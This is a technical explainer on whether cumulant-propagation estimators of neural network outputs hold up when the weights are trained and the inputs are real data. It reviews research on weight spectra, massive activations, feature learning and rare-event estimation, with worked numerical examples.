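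Skewness, the third cumulant divided by the 3/2 power of the variance, measures the problem. It is zero for a Gaussian and 1.64 for the ReLU of a Gaussian with mean 0. A pre-activation that sums four such independent activations with equal positive weights has a skewness of 0.82, and widening the layer does not reduce it unless the new neurons also get substantial weights. With 256 random Gaussian weights, the skewness would typically be about 0.025.

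Theorists have studied this effect by drawing weights from heavy-tailed distributions, which occasionally produce very large values. *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks* (Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti, 2020) proves that infinitely wide networks follow a stable process instead of the usual Gaussian one when their weights are drawn independently from stable distributions, a family that includes heavy-tailed ones. *Deep Stable neural networks* (2021) recounts Radford Neal's finding in the 1990s that the contribution of a single Gaussian weight vanishes as the network widens, while that of a heavy-tailed weight does not. Neal considered this a drawback of Gaussian weights, because a neuron with a negligible contribution can't represent an important feature of the data. A useful network may therefore need some neurons with larger contributions, even though random networks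 are easy to estimate because each contribution is negligible.

The Gaussian approximation can hold even when the weights have a heavy tail. *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Lee, Ayed et al., 2022) gives each neuron its own random variance, which sets the size of all its outgoing weights. As the network widens, the limit is Gaussian for variance distributions that make the largest weight shrink to zero, but not for those that leave the largest weights substantial. In one example, each of the n neurons in a layer has a 2 in n chance of having any outgoing weights, so about two neurons carry the whole signal at any width.

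These theorems describe outputs over random weights, whereas an estimator has to handle random inputs to one fixed network. The last example still applies, because in a typical network of this kind the output over random inputs is a weighted sum of about two ReLU activations, which is far from Gaussian. Every neuron in the next layer depends on those same activations, so the covariances between those neurons don't shrink like 1/√n either, and the shortcut for computing them fails along with the Gaussian assumption.

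### A worked example

Suppose that training has made a wide hidden layer compute a square, so that the pre-activation of the output neuron is

Y = (z² − 1)/√2

where z is again a standard normal variable, the component of the input in one direction. Y has mean 0 and variance 1. It is never below −0.71, whereas a Gaussian with the same mean and variance is below that value 24% of the time.

Training only the last layer can produce a neuron like this. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, studied networks with a random first layer, where the width and the number of training examples both grow like the square of the input dimension. If the target depends on a single direction of the input, the fitted output contains a multiple of (z² − 1)/√2, plus Gaussian noise. The Gaussian theory makes the same predictions for this target as for one that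 spreads the same amount of quadratic signal over many directions, but those predictions are right only for the spread-out target. In a simulation with 50-dimensional inputs and 1,250 hidden neurons, the fitted output was close to Gaussian for the spread-out target and visibly skewed for the single-direction target.

An estimator that treats Y as Gaussian estimates the average of ReLU(Y) as 1/√(2π), or 0.399. Y is positive only when z is above 1 or below −1. Integrating over those two regions gives the true average, which is √2 times the standard normal density at 1, or 1.414 × 0.242 = 0.342. The Gaussian estimate is too high by 0.057.

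ReLU(Y) has a variance of 0.684, so sampling with N runs has a mean squared error of 0.684/N. The Gaussian estimate has a squared error of 0.057², or about 0.0032, so sampling is more accurate with more than about 210 runs. Widening the hidden layer would improve the Gaussian estimate in a random network, but here the error stays at 0.057 because nothing in the calculation depends on the width.

An estimate worth 210 runs would still be useful if it took less arithmetic than 210 runs, but covariance propagation takes more. By Wu and colleagues' operation counts, it takes as much arithmetic as about 700 runs in a network of width 256 with four hidden layers, and this number grows in proportion to the width. The figure of 0.399 also assumes that the estimator has the correct variance for Y. The rank-one calculation showed that the K = 2 algorithm may not.

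The estimate is much worse for rare events. Y exceeds 3 when z² is greater than 1 + 3√2, or 5.24, which happens with probability 0.022. The Gaussian estimate is 0.00135, about 16 times too low, and sampling becomes more accurate than it after about 50 runs. For Y above 5, the true probability is 0.0045 and the Gaussian estimate is about 16,000 times too low, an error that would make a dangerous event look far rarer than it is.

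How much the Gaussian approximation matters also depends on the quantity being estimated. Wen and colleagues found that it correctly predicts the error of their fitted models when both training and testing use squared error, because squared error depends only on means and covariances. It fails when either uses a different loss. In the worked example, the approximation would give the exact average of Y², but it does not give the exact averages of ReLU(Y) or of a threshold.

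### Why tracking more cumulants is not a general cure

Tracking the third cumulant of Y, which is 2.83, does not correct the estimate in this example at leading order. The formula that Wu and colleagues use multiplies the third cumulant by a coefficient of the activation function. For ReLU, that coefficient is zero when the pre-activation has mean 0, so the estimate stays at 0.399.

Adding the fourth cumulant, which is 12, makes the estimate worse. Its correction of −0.199 lowers the estimate to 0.199 and increases the error from 0.057 to 0.143. Another correction, proportional to the square of the third cumulant, adds 0.133 and gives 0.332, close to the truth. But an algorithm that ranks terms by their size in n can drop this correction while keeping the first, because in a random network the fourth cumulant of a single pre-activation is of order 1/n and the square of the third is of order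 1/n². In the trained network neither shrinks with width, so this ranking no longer reliably identifies the terms that matter.

Tracking cumulants up to any fixed order would still fail on some other trained neurons. Suppose that a hidden layer rounds z to one of three values, so that Y is √3 when z is above 0.97, −√3 when z is below −0.97, and 0 otherwise. A wide layer of ReLU neurons can approximate these steps closely. Y then takes each outer value with probability 1/6, and its first five cumulants are identical to those of a standard Gaussian. An estimator given all five exactly would still return 0.399, while the true average of ReLU(Y) is √3/6, or 0.289. Sampling becomes more accurate than this estimate after about 34 runs. With more steps, Y can match more of the Gaussian's cumulants, since a suitable variable with m values can match the first 2m − 1. Each additional order multiplies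 the basic algorithm's running time by n, so adding orders isn't a practical fix.

Gradient descent produces structure of higher degree as the step size grows. In the analysis by Moniri and colleagues, a z² component appears when the step size grows faster than n^(1/4), a z³ component above n^(1/3), and a z⁴ component above n^(3/8). The number of components increases without limit as the exponent approaches 1/2. The analysis covers one large step followed by fitting the last layer, so it doesn't show which degrees dominate after thousands of ordinary steps. That presumably depends on which degrees reduce the loss on the task.

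A simpler case is a network with a random first layer and a trained second layer, where the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects cumulant propagation to fail. The strictest requirement in ARC's *Competing with sampling* is that an estimator match sampling on this network for every choice of second-layer weights. One bad choice is to put all the second-layer weight on one neuron. The final pre-activation is then the ReLU of a Gaussian, which has nonzero higher-order cumulants and a skewness of 1.64 at any width.

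However, a worst-case analysis covers weights that no training run would produce. The accuracy the estimators lose in practice depends on how strongly training aligns successive layers and concentrates their weights.

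## What the weights and activations of trained networks look like

An estimator such as cumulant propagation needs the distribution of each layer's activations over inputs, with the weights held fixed. Most published measurements of trained networks instead describe how the numbers in a weight matrix are spread. These measurements can show that the weights are no longer independent random draws, but not how much error this causes in an estimate, because that error depends on what the weights do to the inputs.

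### Single weights

Taken one at a time, most trained weights still look Gaussian. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (Si, Jiang and Shen, 2025) examined nine large language and vision models, discarded all weights more than three standard deviations from the mean, and reported average kurtosis between 2.83 and 3.33 for the rest. Kurtosis is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a full Gaussian and 2.83 for a Gaussian trimmed in this way. Only one model matches the trimmed value. The other eight had roughly two to three times as many weights beyond the cutoff as a Gaussian would, so their tails are somewhat heavier.

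Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, fitted a curve to the weights of each matrix in 12 language models from seven families, leaving out the largest and smallest 10% of the weights in each matrix. The curve's shape parameter is about 1.20 for Gaussian weights and lower for more spread-out ones. Each block of a language model has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which is an MLP with one hidden layer. The median for feed-forward matrices was between 1.186 and 1.204 in every model. The query and key matrices, which determine how much each position draws on the others, were further from Gaussian. Their medians were 1.10 to 1.16 in five models and 0.76 to 0.99 in OLMo-1 and OLMo-2.

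In all eight models that could be examined block by block, the weights that Ding set aside included a few isolated ones far larger than the rest. The largest weight in a typical block was between 7 and 28 times the 99th percentile, depending on the model, and in one block of OLMo-1 it was 107 times. For Gaussian weights the ratio would be a little over 2. If a neuron has 4,096 incoming weights and one of them is 28 times the 99th percentile, that weight contributes more than half of the variance of the neuron's pre-activation, assuming the inputs vary equally and independently. This violates the condition that no single input dominates the sum, but only for the few neurons that have such a weight.

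Si and colleagues also conclude that trained weights are close to independent draws from one Gaussian. A histogram can't support the claim of independence, because it ignores where each weight sits in the matrix. Sorting the entries of a random matrix by size would destroy their independence but leave the histogram unchanged.

An experiment on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct shows how much the arrangement of the weights matters. Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026), in *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, grouped weights with similar values in each matrix and gave every weight in a group the same value. The model then had a perplexity of 9.08 (lower perplexity means better text prediction). In one feed-forward matrix, they replaced the 32 shared values with random draws from a Gaussian. When they assigned the draws in the original order, so that the group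 with the largest weights still had the largest value, perplexity rose only to 9.17. When they assigned the draws in random order, it rose to 9.76. In the much smaller SmolLM2-135M, perplexity rose from 27.52 to 28.35 with the original order and to 43.92 with random order.

The exact values in that matrix are therefore nearly dispensable, as long as their arrangement is kept. This means the estimators depend less on the weights' Gaussian distribution, which training mostly preserves, than on their independence, which a histogram does not test.

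### Singular values

A better test of independence uses the singular values of the whole matrix. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called its singular value. When the entries of a large matrix are independent and have equal variance, its singular values fill a fixed range and are distributed according to the Marchenko–Pastur law. For the n × n random matrices that Wu and colleagues study, the range is 0 to about 2.83 at any large width. Singular values well outside this range are evidence of structure.

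Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney applied this test to trained networks in a series of papers from 2019 on. They reported that the singular values of small or old networks had a random-looking range with a few larger values above it, while those of the best networks of the time had no such boundary and tailed off gradually, roughly as a power law. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, stress that these heavy tails are in the singular values and not in the individual weights. Theories that assume weights are drawn independently from a heavy-tailed distribution therefore describe a different departure from randomness. Hodgkinson and colleagues propose a random-matrix model in which the tails come from correlations in the data, the progress of optimization and structure in the singular directions.

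Other researchers dispute the power laws. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) analyzed image classifiers ranging from an MLP with three hidden layers of 512 neurons to the large networks AlexNet and VGG19. Most of the singular values, called the bulk, still behaved like those of a random matrix. The gaps between neighboring values passed a statistical test for randomness in every layer tested. The entries of the singular directions also looked like random Gaussian numbers, except in the directions with the largest singular values. Those values were outliers above the bulk, and in most networks they did not follow a power law.

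Newer work has not settled the question. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) repeats a warning from statisticians that, without a very large sample, no test can reliably distinguish a power law from a log-normal distribution. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, computed power-law exponents for up to 499 language models and found about 2.85 for both Llama-3.1 and a further-trained version of it. The exponents are useful for tracing which model descends from which, but they aren't evidence of heavy tails, because the formula treats the top half of the squared singular values as the tail, whatever their distribution. A lower exponent is supposed to mean a heavier tail, yet the formula gives about 2.12 for a large square matrix of independent random numbers, which has no heavy tail.

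Both sides agree that the largest singular values are far from random, which matters more for the estimators than the dispute does. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found the same in the language models BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three, the query matrices had larger outliers and followed the random-matrix law less closely than the attention-output matrices, which carry the result of attention back into the rest of the network.

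Staats and colleagues also ran the models on text, with the weights fixed, and found the main directions in which each layer's activations vary across inputs. In one feed-forward matrix of BERT, the input directions of the outliers had overlaps above 0.5 with these main directions, where 1 means identical and the best match for a random direction would be about 0.11. Singular directions from the bulk overlapped much less. The matrix has therefore adapted to the activations it receives, whereas the proof for random networks requires each layer's weights to be independent of them. In Pythia, the overlap was already present after 1,000 training steps.

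### Lazy training and feature learning

How far training moves a network from its random start depends on how the initial weights and the learning rate scale with width. In lazy training, the output changes but the hidden neurons respond to inputs almost as they did at initialization. In feature learning, their responses change as well. *MuCon* (2026), a study of an optimizer, formally defines laziness using the linearized network, which is the first-order approximation to the network around its initial weights. A layer is lazy if, as the network grows, the difference between its actual change and the change in the linearized network becomes negligible relative to the linearized change.

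A rough calculation for one gradient step on one example shows where the two regimes come from. Let η be the learning rate, hⱼ the activation of neuron j in one hidden layer, and bᵢ the output weight of neuron i in the next. The step changes the weight from j to i by about η·bᵢ·hⱼ. On the same example, the pre-activation of neuron i then changes by

η · bᵢ · (h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²) ≈ n · η · bᵢ

Each weight moved in proportion to the activation it multiplies, so every term in the sum is positive, and tiny changes to individual weights can add up to a large effect. If the weight changes had random signs, the total would be only about √n · η · bᵢ.

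The output changes by the sum of bᵢ · n · η · bᵢ over all neurons, and the learning rate must keep this sum from growing with width. Under the standard scaling, output weights are of size 1/√n, so η has to shrink like 1/n and training is lazy. Under the maximal-update scaling, output weights start at size 1/n, so η can stay constant and the hidden neurons learn features. With constant factors left out, a network of width 10,000 gives these sizes:

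| | Standard scaling, η = 1/n | Maximal-update scaling, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial hidden weight | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Change in each hidden weight | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Change in a hidden pre-activation | 0.01 | 1 |
| Change in the output | 1 | 1 |
| Singular value of the weight change | 0.01 | 1 |

Each hidden weight moves by only 1% even under maximal-update scaling, but the pre-activation changes by as much as its typical size. The last row explains the spectra. A change with a singular value of 1 is comparable to the largest singular values of a random matrix, so a few steps in similar directions can produce an outlier, while a change with a singular value of 0.01 is too small to stand out from the bulk. This agrees with Thamm and colleagues, who trained networks in both regimes and found that the lazy ones still matched the random-matrix predictions. The most accurate networks were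 between the two extremes.

Networks of practical size don't always follow such scaling laws. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) reports that MLPs with standard scaling learn features in their hidden layers at every width if the learning rate shrinks like 1/√n, more slowly than in the lazy column of the table. With the learning rate that worked best at width 256, the predicted behavior was visible after 10 steps only at widths of 2,048 or more.

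Depth can also make a network lazy. *MuCon* considers networks of L blocks, in which each block multiplies its input by two weight matrices, scales the result by 1/L^α and adds it to the input. The linearized network omits the interaction between changes to the two matrices. This interaction is of order L^(α−1) relative to the linear part of the change. With α = ½, it is about 10% for 100 blocks and shrinks as more blocks are added, whereas with α = 1 it doesn't shrink with depth.

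The weights of real language models move far from their initial values during training. Ding compared the initial and final weights of five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In 347 of 360 matrices, the change was larger than the initial matrix. The cosine similarity between initial and final weights, which is 1 for matrices that differ only in scale and 0 for unrelated ones, had medians from 0.03 to 0.47. For the attention-output matrices and the second feed-forward matrices, the medians were 0.03 to 0.09 at every model size, so the component along the initial matrix typically makes up less than 1% of the final matrix's squared size.

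Staats and colleagues interpret the attention-output matrices of Pythia-410M as close to their initial random state, because the matrices' singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. According to Ding's measurements, however, those matrices are nearly unrelated to their initial values and several times larger. (Staats and colleagues fitted the law using each matrix's own variance, so growth alone would not affect the fit.) Training therefore produced most of the random-looking part in these models, and a good fit to the Marchenko–Pastur law doesn't establish that this part is independent of the other layers or of the data.

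### Whether the random-looking bulk affects behavior

In some image networks, deleting the bulk does little harm, as we would expect if it were only noise. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) describes trained networks in which a few outliers hold nearly all the learned information and setting the bulk to zero does not reduce accuracy. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that when a weight matrix is the sum of a structured part and independent random numbers, removing the random numbers barely changes the output.

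Removing singular values does more harm in language models. Staats and colleagues divided the singular values of each matrix in Pythia-410M into ten equal groups by size, set one group to zero in all matrices of one type, and measured the rise in perplexity. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. In the feed-forward matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. Those smallest values were outliers below the random range, so this result is not evidence that the middle of the bulk matters. For the query, key and value matrices, the damage declined gradually from the largest values to the smallest, with no clear point below which the values were only noise.

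Fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, makes the small singular values more important. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed within the variation between random seeds. When they removed the same tenth after fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply.

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found a related effect in ten language models. The unembedding is a model's last matrix, which turns the final hidden state into a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Changing the state along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values moved the scores less than an equally large change in random directions did. But it changed the predicted probabilities several times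 as much on average, because those directions account for a large share of the difference in score between the most likely tokens. An estimator that is accurate for the average score could therefore still estimate the loss poorly.

How important large singular values appear also depends on what is measured. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, deleted the top 1% of singular directions from the query and key matrices in nine layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell by 25.1 points, to 32.7%, compared with a drop of only 2.6 points for control edits in random directions. Yet the deletion raised perplexity on ordinary text by only 0.10, so average loss alone would have made those directions look unimportant.

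Random weights cannot always be treated as noise, because a network's trained layers can come to depend on them. Staats and colleagues trained an MLP on small photographs with its first two layers frozen at their initial values. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when all layers were trained. When they removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in the first two layers, the fully trained network still had 50% accuracy, but the partly frozen one fell to random guessing. Its later layers had learned to use the particular random numbers in the frozen layers. In a separate comparison, removing the smallest fifth of the singular values barely affected a network that had learned features but clearly reduced the accuracy of a lazy one.

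A layer frozen at its random initial weights passes every test of randomness, but the network as a whole isn't random, because the trained layers depend on the frozen one. ARC expects cumulant propagation to fail in a similar case, where the first-layer weights are random and the second-layer weights are trained. An estimator has to account for everything the bulk contributes to the average output, useful or not, so deleting the bulk isn't quite the right test either. Treating the bulk as random would be safe if redrawing it from the same distribution, with everything else fixed, barely changed the average output. The frozen layers would probably fail that test, because the later layers fit only one particular draw.

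### What the activations look like over inputs

The clearest measurements of activations over inputs come from language models, where a few coordinates of the hidden state can take very large values. Mingjie Sun and colleagues named these values "massive activations" in 2024 and found that they act much like constant bias terms. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical activation size in their layer, and tracks their growth during training in nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they first appear at one particular layer in models of many sizes and families.

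In a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, a single coordinate 1,000 times the typical size makes up 99.6% of the squared length. How much this harms an estimate depends on whether the coordinate varies between tokens. If it were the same for every token, it would only shift the means in the next layer, which cumulant propagation tracks. If it were 1,000 for one token in a hundred and close to 0 for the rest, its skewness would be almost 10, compared with 1.64 for the ReLU of a Gaussian. Any neuron with a substantial weight on that coordinate would then be far from Gaussian.

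There is evidence that massive activations switch on for only some tokens. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a single input coordinate of one feed-forward block. When that coordinate passes a certain level, the block's output becomes approximately a quadratic function of its input, and the massive activations appear. Covariance propagation misses this kind of structure, a strong quadratic response to one number per input, in a trained MLP.

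Shihab and colleagues measured a different departure from Gaussian behavior in attention scores, which the query and key matrices produce for pairs of tokens. Each score is a sum over singular directions, where each term includes a product of two activations. If the tokens' representations were independent Gaussian vectors and 128 directions contributed equally, the kurtosis would be 3 + 6/128, or about 3.05. In the layers of Llama-3.1-8B where their theory applied, the singular values were so unequal that the effective number of directions was typically about 6, which would give a kurtosis of about 4. On real text, deleting the top 1% of directions lowered the measured kurtosis by 31%. The scores are therefore less Gaussian partly because training concentrated the weights in a few directions. However, an attention score differs from an MLP pre-activation because it multiplies two activations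 together.

There is much less evidence for MLPs. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) measured the kurtosis of pre-activations over images in a fully connected network with two hidden layers. Kurtosis rose in both layers as the researchers repeatedly trained the network and removed its smallest weights. This fits the expectation that sums of fewer and larger contributions are less Gaussian, though pruning is a much stronger intervention than ordinary training. *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks* (2022) is less relevant to the estimators than it sounds, because it studies how pre-activations are distributed in a random network when the input is held fixed.

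None of these studies measured joint third or fourth cumulants of different neurons over inputs, or how strongly the next layer's trained weights add them up. That sum determines the error of cumulant propagation, and it can be large even when the kurtosis of single neurons is close to 3. Measuring this error would not be hard for a small MLP. A researcher could run the trained network on many Gaussian inputs, record the true mean and variance of every pre-activation, and compare them layer by layer with the values from covariance propagation. The language-model measurements can't replace this experiment because they used real text, so they don't separate the effects of training on the weights from non-Gaussianity already in the data.

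## Inputs that are real data and not Gaussian noise

Activations in a trained network can be far from Gaussian because of the weights, the data or both. Wu and colleagues rule out the data as a cause by using independent Gaussian inputs. A deployed network's inputs are sentences or photographs, and nobody has a formula for their distribution, so developers have only examples to work from.

### What the estimators require of inputs

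Cumulant propagation could start from any input distribution with a formula for its cumulants, but independent Gaussian inputs have two further advantages. They make every pre-activation in the first hidden layer exactly Gaussian, and they keep the covariances between neurons small when the weights are random.

A formal specification of a distribution is enough to draw samples from it, but does not provide its cumulants. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, required only a formal specification, and ARC's *Low probability estimation in language models* gives the output of a generative model as an example. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies trained language models, notes that ARC's guarantees for cumulant propagation cover only random MLPs and closed-form inputs. Wu and colleagues list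 inputs known only through examples as a key open challenge.

Real data can break the method even if every weight is random. Suppose the inputs are 256-pixel images, each pixel has variance 1, and overall brightness accounts for half of the total variance. Every neuron in the first hidden layer then responds to brightness. In a random network of width 256, the covariance between two pre-activations is typically about 1, compared with 0.125 for independent inputs. The covariance stays at about 1 in wider networks if brightness still accounts for half of the variance. The shortcut for passing covariances through ReLU keeps a term of 0.25 and omits one of about 0.04, which is 16% of the kept term, compared with 2% for independent inputs.

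Brightness may not be Gaussian either. If half the images are light and half are dark, a typical pre-activation is a Gaussian shifted up or down by one standard deviation. Its kurtosis is about 2.5, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, again at any width. A random weighted sum is close to Gaussian only when the input's variance is spread over many directions.

Low-order cumulants leave out most of the important structure in text. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) proves that if two distributions over text agree on how often every combination of up to k tokens occurs, then the vectors that a language model computes from those tokens have the same moments up to order k. An estimator that keeps only means and covariances therefore has no information about any pattern that involves three or more tokens.

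Keeping higher-order cumulants takes a lot of computation and is statistically difficult. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. The third cumulants of such images have nearly 5 billion distinct entries, about 30 times the number of pixel values in the training set. There is also a mathematical obstacle, which Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) ran into when they tried to build artificial data for *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. No distribution has a nonzero third cumulant and zeros at every higher order. More generally, a list of cumulants that is zero beyond some order describes possible data only if the data are Gaussian.

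### Training a network on means and covariances

Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, tested how well the first two orders, mean and covariance, work on real images. They described each class of images by a separate mean and covariance, because a mixture of classes is far from Gaussian even if each class is close to Gaussian. They used covariance propagation to calculate the mean and covariance of the network's output for each class. With squared error as the loss, the expected loss for a class is the sum of the output variances plus the squared distance between the mean output and the correct answer.

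Fischer and colleagues trained the weights by gradient descent on this calculated loss, so no individual image passed through the network during training. They then put the weights into an ordinary network and measured its accuracy on real test images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used networks of width 100 with one to four hidden layers and the activation function z + z²/2.

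Ordinary training on images reached an accuracy of about 94% or more. Training on the calculated loss gave an accuracy 3.3 percentage points lower. To find the source of the gap, the researchers trained ordinary networks on artificial images drawn from the Gaussian for each class, and accuracy fell by 2.4 points. Most of the gap therefore came from treating the inputs as Gaussian, and about 0.9 points came from treating the hidden layers that way.

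They also built a task that cannot be solved from means and covariances alone, because its two classes share both and differ only in their higher cumulants. Ordinary networks reached about 96% accuracy, while networks trained on means and covariances did no better than guessing. Adding the input's higher cumulants to the first layer's calculation nearly closed the gap, even though the later layers still used only means and covariances. This is encouraging for real data because it suggests that an estimator might need the higher orders, which take more computation, only in the first layer. However, the inputs had only two dimensions, so the tables of cumulants were tiny.

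The CIFAR-10 result is less encouraging than it looks because the networks classify images poorly. Those trained on the calculated loss reached 37.6% accuracy, slightly more than the 34.8% of those trained on images, but both are far below the accuracy of convolutional networks, which are designed for images. Fischer and colleagues suggest that summing over 3,072 inputs dilutes the higher cumulants, so small fully connected networks use little beyond the means and covariances. The Gaussian description fits these networks because they have not learned the image structure that it leaves out.

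Accuracy after training also does not measure the error of an estimate. Fischer and colleagues' most direct evidence on that error comes from a task with two-dimensional inputs drawn from a known mixture of four Gaussians. They compared the calculated distribution of the output with the actual one in 50 random and 50 trained networks. The mismatch was larger after training and grew with depth, but they describe it as modest. They did not compare the calculation with sampling using equal compute.

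### Which statistics networks learn first

Whether means and covariances are enough also depends on how long the network has trained. Refinetti and colleagues trained copies of an image classifier, ResNet18, from the same initial weights on different data. One copy trained on CIFAR-10, and another on artificial images drawn for each class from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as that class's real images. For about the first 50 training steps, both copies had the same accuracy on real test images. Copies trained on more realistic artificial images with higher-order structure matched the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy for about 1,000 or 2,000 steps, depending on how realistic the images were.

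The order in which networks learn these statistics doesn't depend on starting from random weights. One network had already trained on another large image collection, and its weights were large and strongly correlated. It learned the statistics in the same order, only faster.

Belrose and colleagues reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on artificial ones. Accuracy on images that matched only the low-order statistics rose early in training and later fell. They also edited real images so that the mean and covariance matched those of another class. After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the other class, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing.

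To explain this, they expand the average loss as a sum over the moments of the data, each multiplied by a derivative of the loss. At the start of training, the higher-order terms are small because the term of order k is divided by k!. Training then makes the derivatives correlate with the moments, so these terms grow.

Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, found that for about 1,000 training steps, a diffusion model, which generates images by learning to remove noise, removed noise equally well from real images and from Gaussian ones with the same mean and covariance. They then analyzed a single neuron that has to find one special direction among d. The overlap between the neuron's weights and that direction, α, starts at about 1/√d. If the direction shows up in the covariance, each step increases α in proportion to α itself. If it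 first shows up in the fourth cumulant, the increase is proportional to α³. With d = 10,000, α starts at 0.01 and α³ is 0.000001, so the initial signal is weaker by a factor of 10,000. They proved that the number of samples needed grows roughly like d in the first case and at least like d³ in the second. But if the higher-order structure is correlated with the structure in the covariance, the neuron can learn it from a number of samples proportional to d.

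Language models follow a similar order at first. Belrose and colleagues tested the Pythia models on artificial text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. The loss fell to a low point after 64 to 256 training steps and rose until about step 1,000. It then fell again, probably because the models had learned to pick up the statistics of a text while reading it. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, cites two studies from 2025 that also found language models learning the frequencies of single tokens and pairs early. It cautions that networks may simply learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in nature may happen to be low-order.

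Either explanation is a problem for an estimator that receives only the mean and covariance of the data and treats the inputs as Gaussian. Even if it made no errors inside the network, it would return the network's average on the artificial data. That is close to the average on real data early in training, but late in training the image classifiers' accuracy on the artificial data often fell below 10%, so the estimate would be far below a well-trained classifier's accuracy on real images. For text that matches real text only in its adjacent pairs, the lowest possible loss is 2.04 bits per byte, so an estimate based on those pairs could not be lower than that, however well the model predicted real text.

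The size of the problem depends on the data. On MNIST, Belrose and colleagues saw little decline in accuracy on the artificial images, probably because digits drawn from a class's mean and covariance are still recognizable. On CIFAR-10, the same procedure produces images that look nothing like airplanes or cats. The good results that Fischer and colleagues got on MNIST are therefore only weak evidence that similar results would hold for photographs.

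However, an estimator may not need every higher cumulant. Refinetti and colleagues noticed that networks trained on two kinds of realistic artificial images performed alike for a long time, although the images' third and fourth cumulants presumably differed. They suggest, but did not test, that only part of each cumulant matters at that stage, perhaps a part that a few directions can describe. If so, the tables would be much smaller.

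### Fitting the data and then computing through the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes using real examples only to learn the input distribution. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC's Winer describes first choosing a family of distributions and fitting its parameters to the examples. The network's average output over the fitted distribution is then calculated mechanistically, without running the examples through the network.

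A one-dimensional example shows the possible gain. Suppose x is normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0, and we want to estimate the probability that x exceeds 3, which is 0.00135. The direct method is to take the fraction of T samples that exceed 3. This estimate has variance 0.00135 × 0.99865 / T, or about 0.00135/T.

The alternative is to fit the mean by averaging the samples, then calculate the probability from the normal formula. The estimated mean has a variance of 1/T. A small error in it changes the calculated probability by that error times the normal density at 3, which is 0.00443. The variance of the probability estimate is therefore about 0.00443²/T, some 70 times smaller than for counting. With 10,000 samples, the typical error is 27% of the true value for counting and about 3% for fitting. Both errors shrink at the same rate as T grows, so their ratio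 stays the same.

The gain comes from assuming that x is normal with a known variance. If the variance must also be estimated from the samples, the gain drops from a factor of about 70 to about 12. If x is not normal, the fitted estimate has an error that more samples cannot remove. Suppose x has mean 0 and variance 1 but follows a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides. The probability that x exceeds 3 is then 0.0072. Fitting a normal distribution still gives about 0.00135, less than a fifth of the true value, and counting is more accurate with more than about 210 samples.

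Checking the fit against the data would reveal this mistake, since about 72 of 10,000 samples would exceed 3, while the normal fit predicts 13 or 14. The error would be much harder to notice further out. The probability of exceeding 6 is about 1 in 10,000 for the Laplace distribution and about 100,000 times smaller for the normal fit. But 10,000 samples would contain only about one such value on average, and it would not be surprising to see none. This matters because rare events are the reason ARC wants mechanistic estimates.

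Extrapolating a fitted distribution can still be useful. Wu and Hilton fitted a distribution to the scores that small language models gave to possible outputs, and used it to estimate the probability of rare ones. This beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that lead to the rare output. They fitted activations inside the model rather than its inputs, so the comparison with fitting an input distribution is only indirect.

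More flexible families of distributions reduce the bias. The simplest is a mixture of Gaussians. An estimator can treat each component separately and average the results, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of components. Refinetti and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of two or ten Gaussians in place of real images from two broad classes. The networks trained on ten Gaussians eventually did better on real images, but both sets of networks stopped matching a network trained on real images at about the same point in training.

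Winer also mentions a generative diffusion model, which turns Gaussian noise into realistic data. Attaching one to the front of the network gives a combined network with Gaussian inputs, as the theory requires. But the generator is a trained network, so this replaces the problem of real data with the problem of trained weights. A diffusion model also removes noise in many steps, which makes the combined network deeper, and the error of cumulant propagation grows with depth. Winer assumes that the generator's parameters are independent Gaussians, which would not be true of a generator trained on real images.

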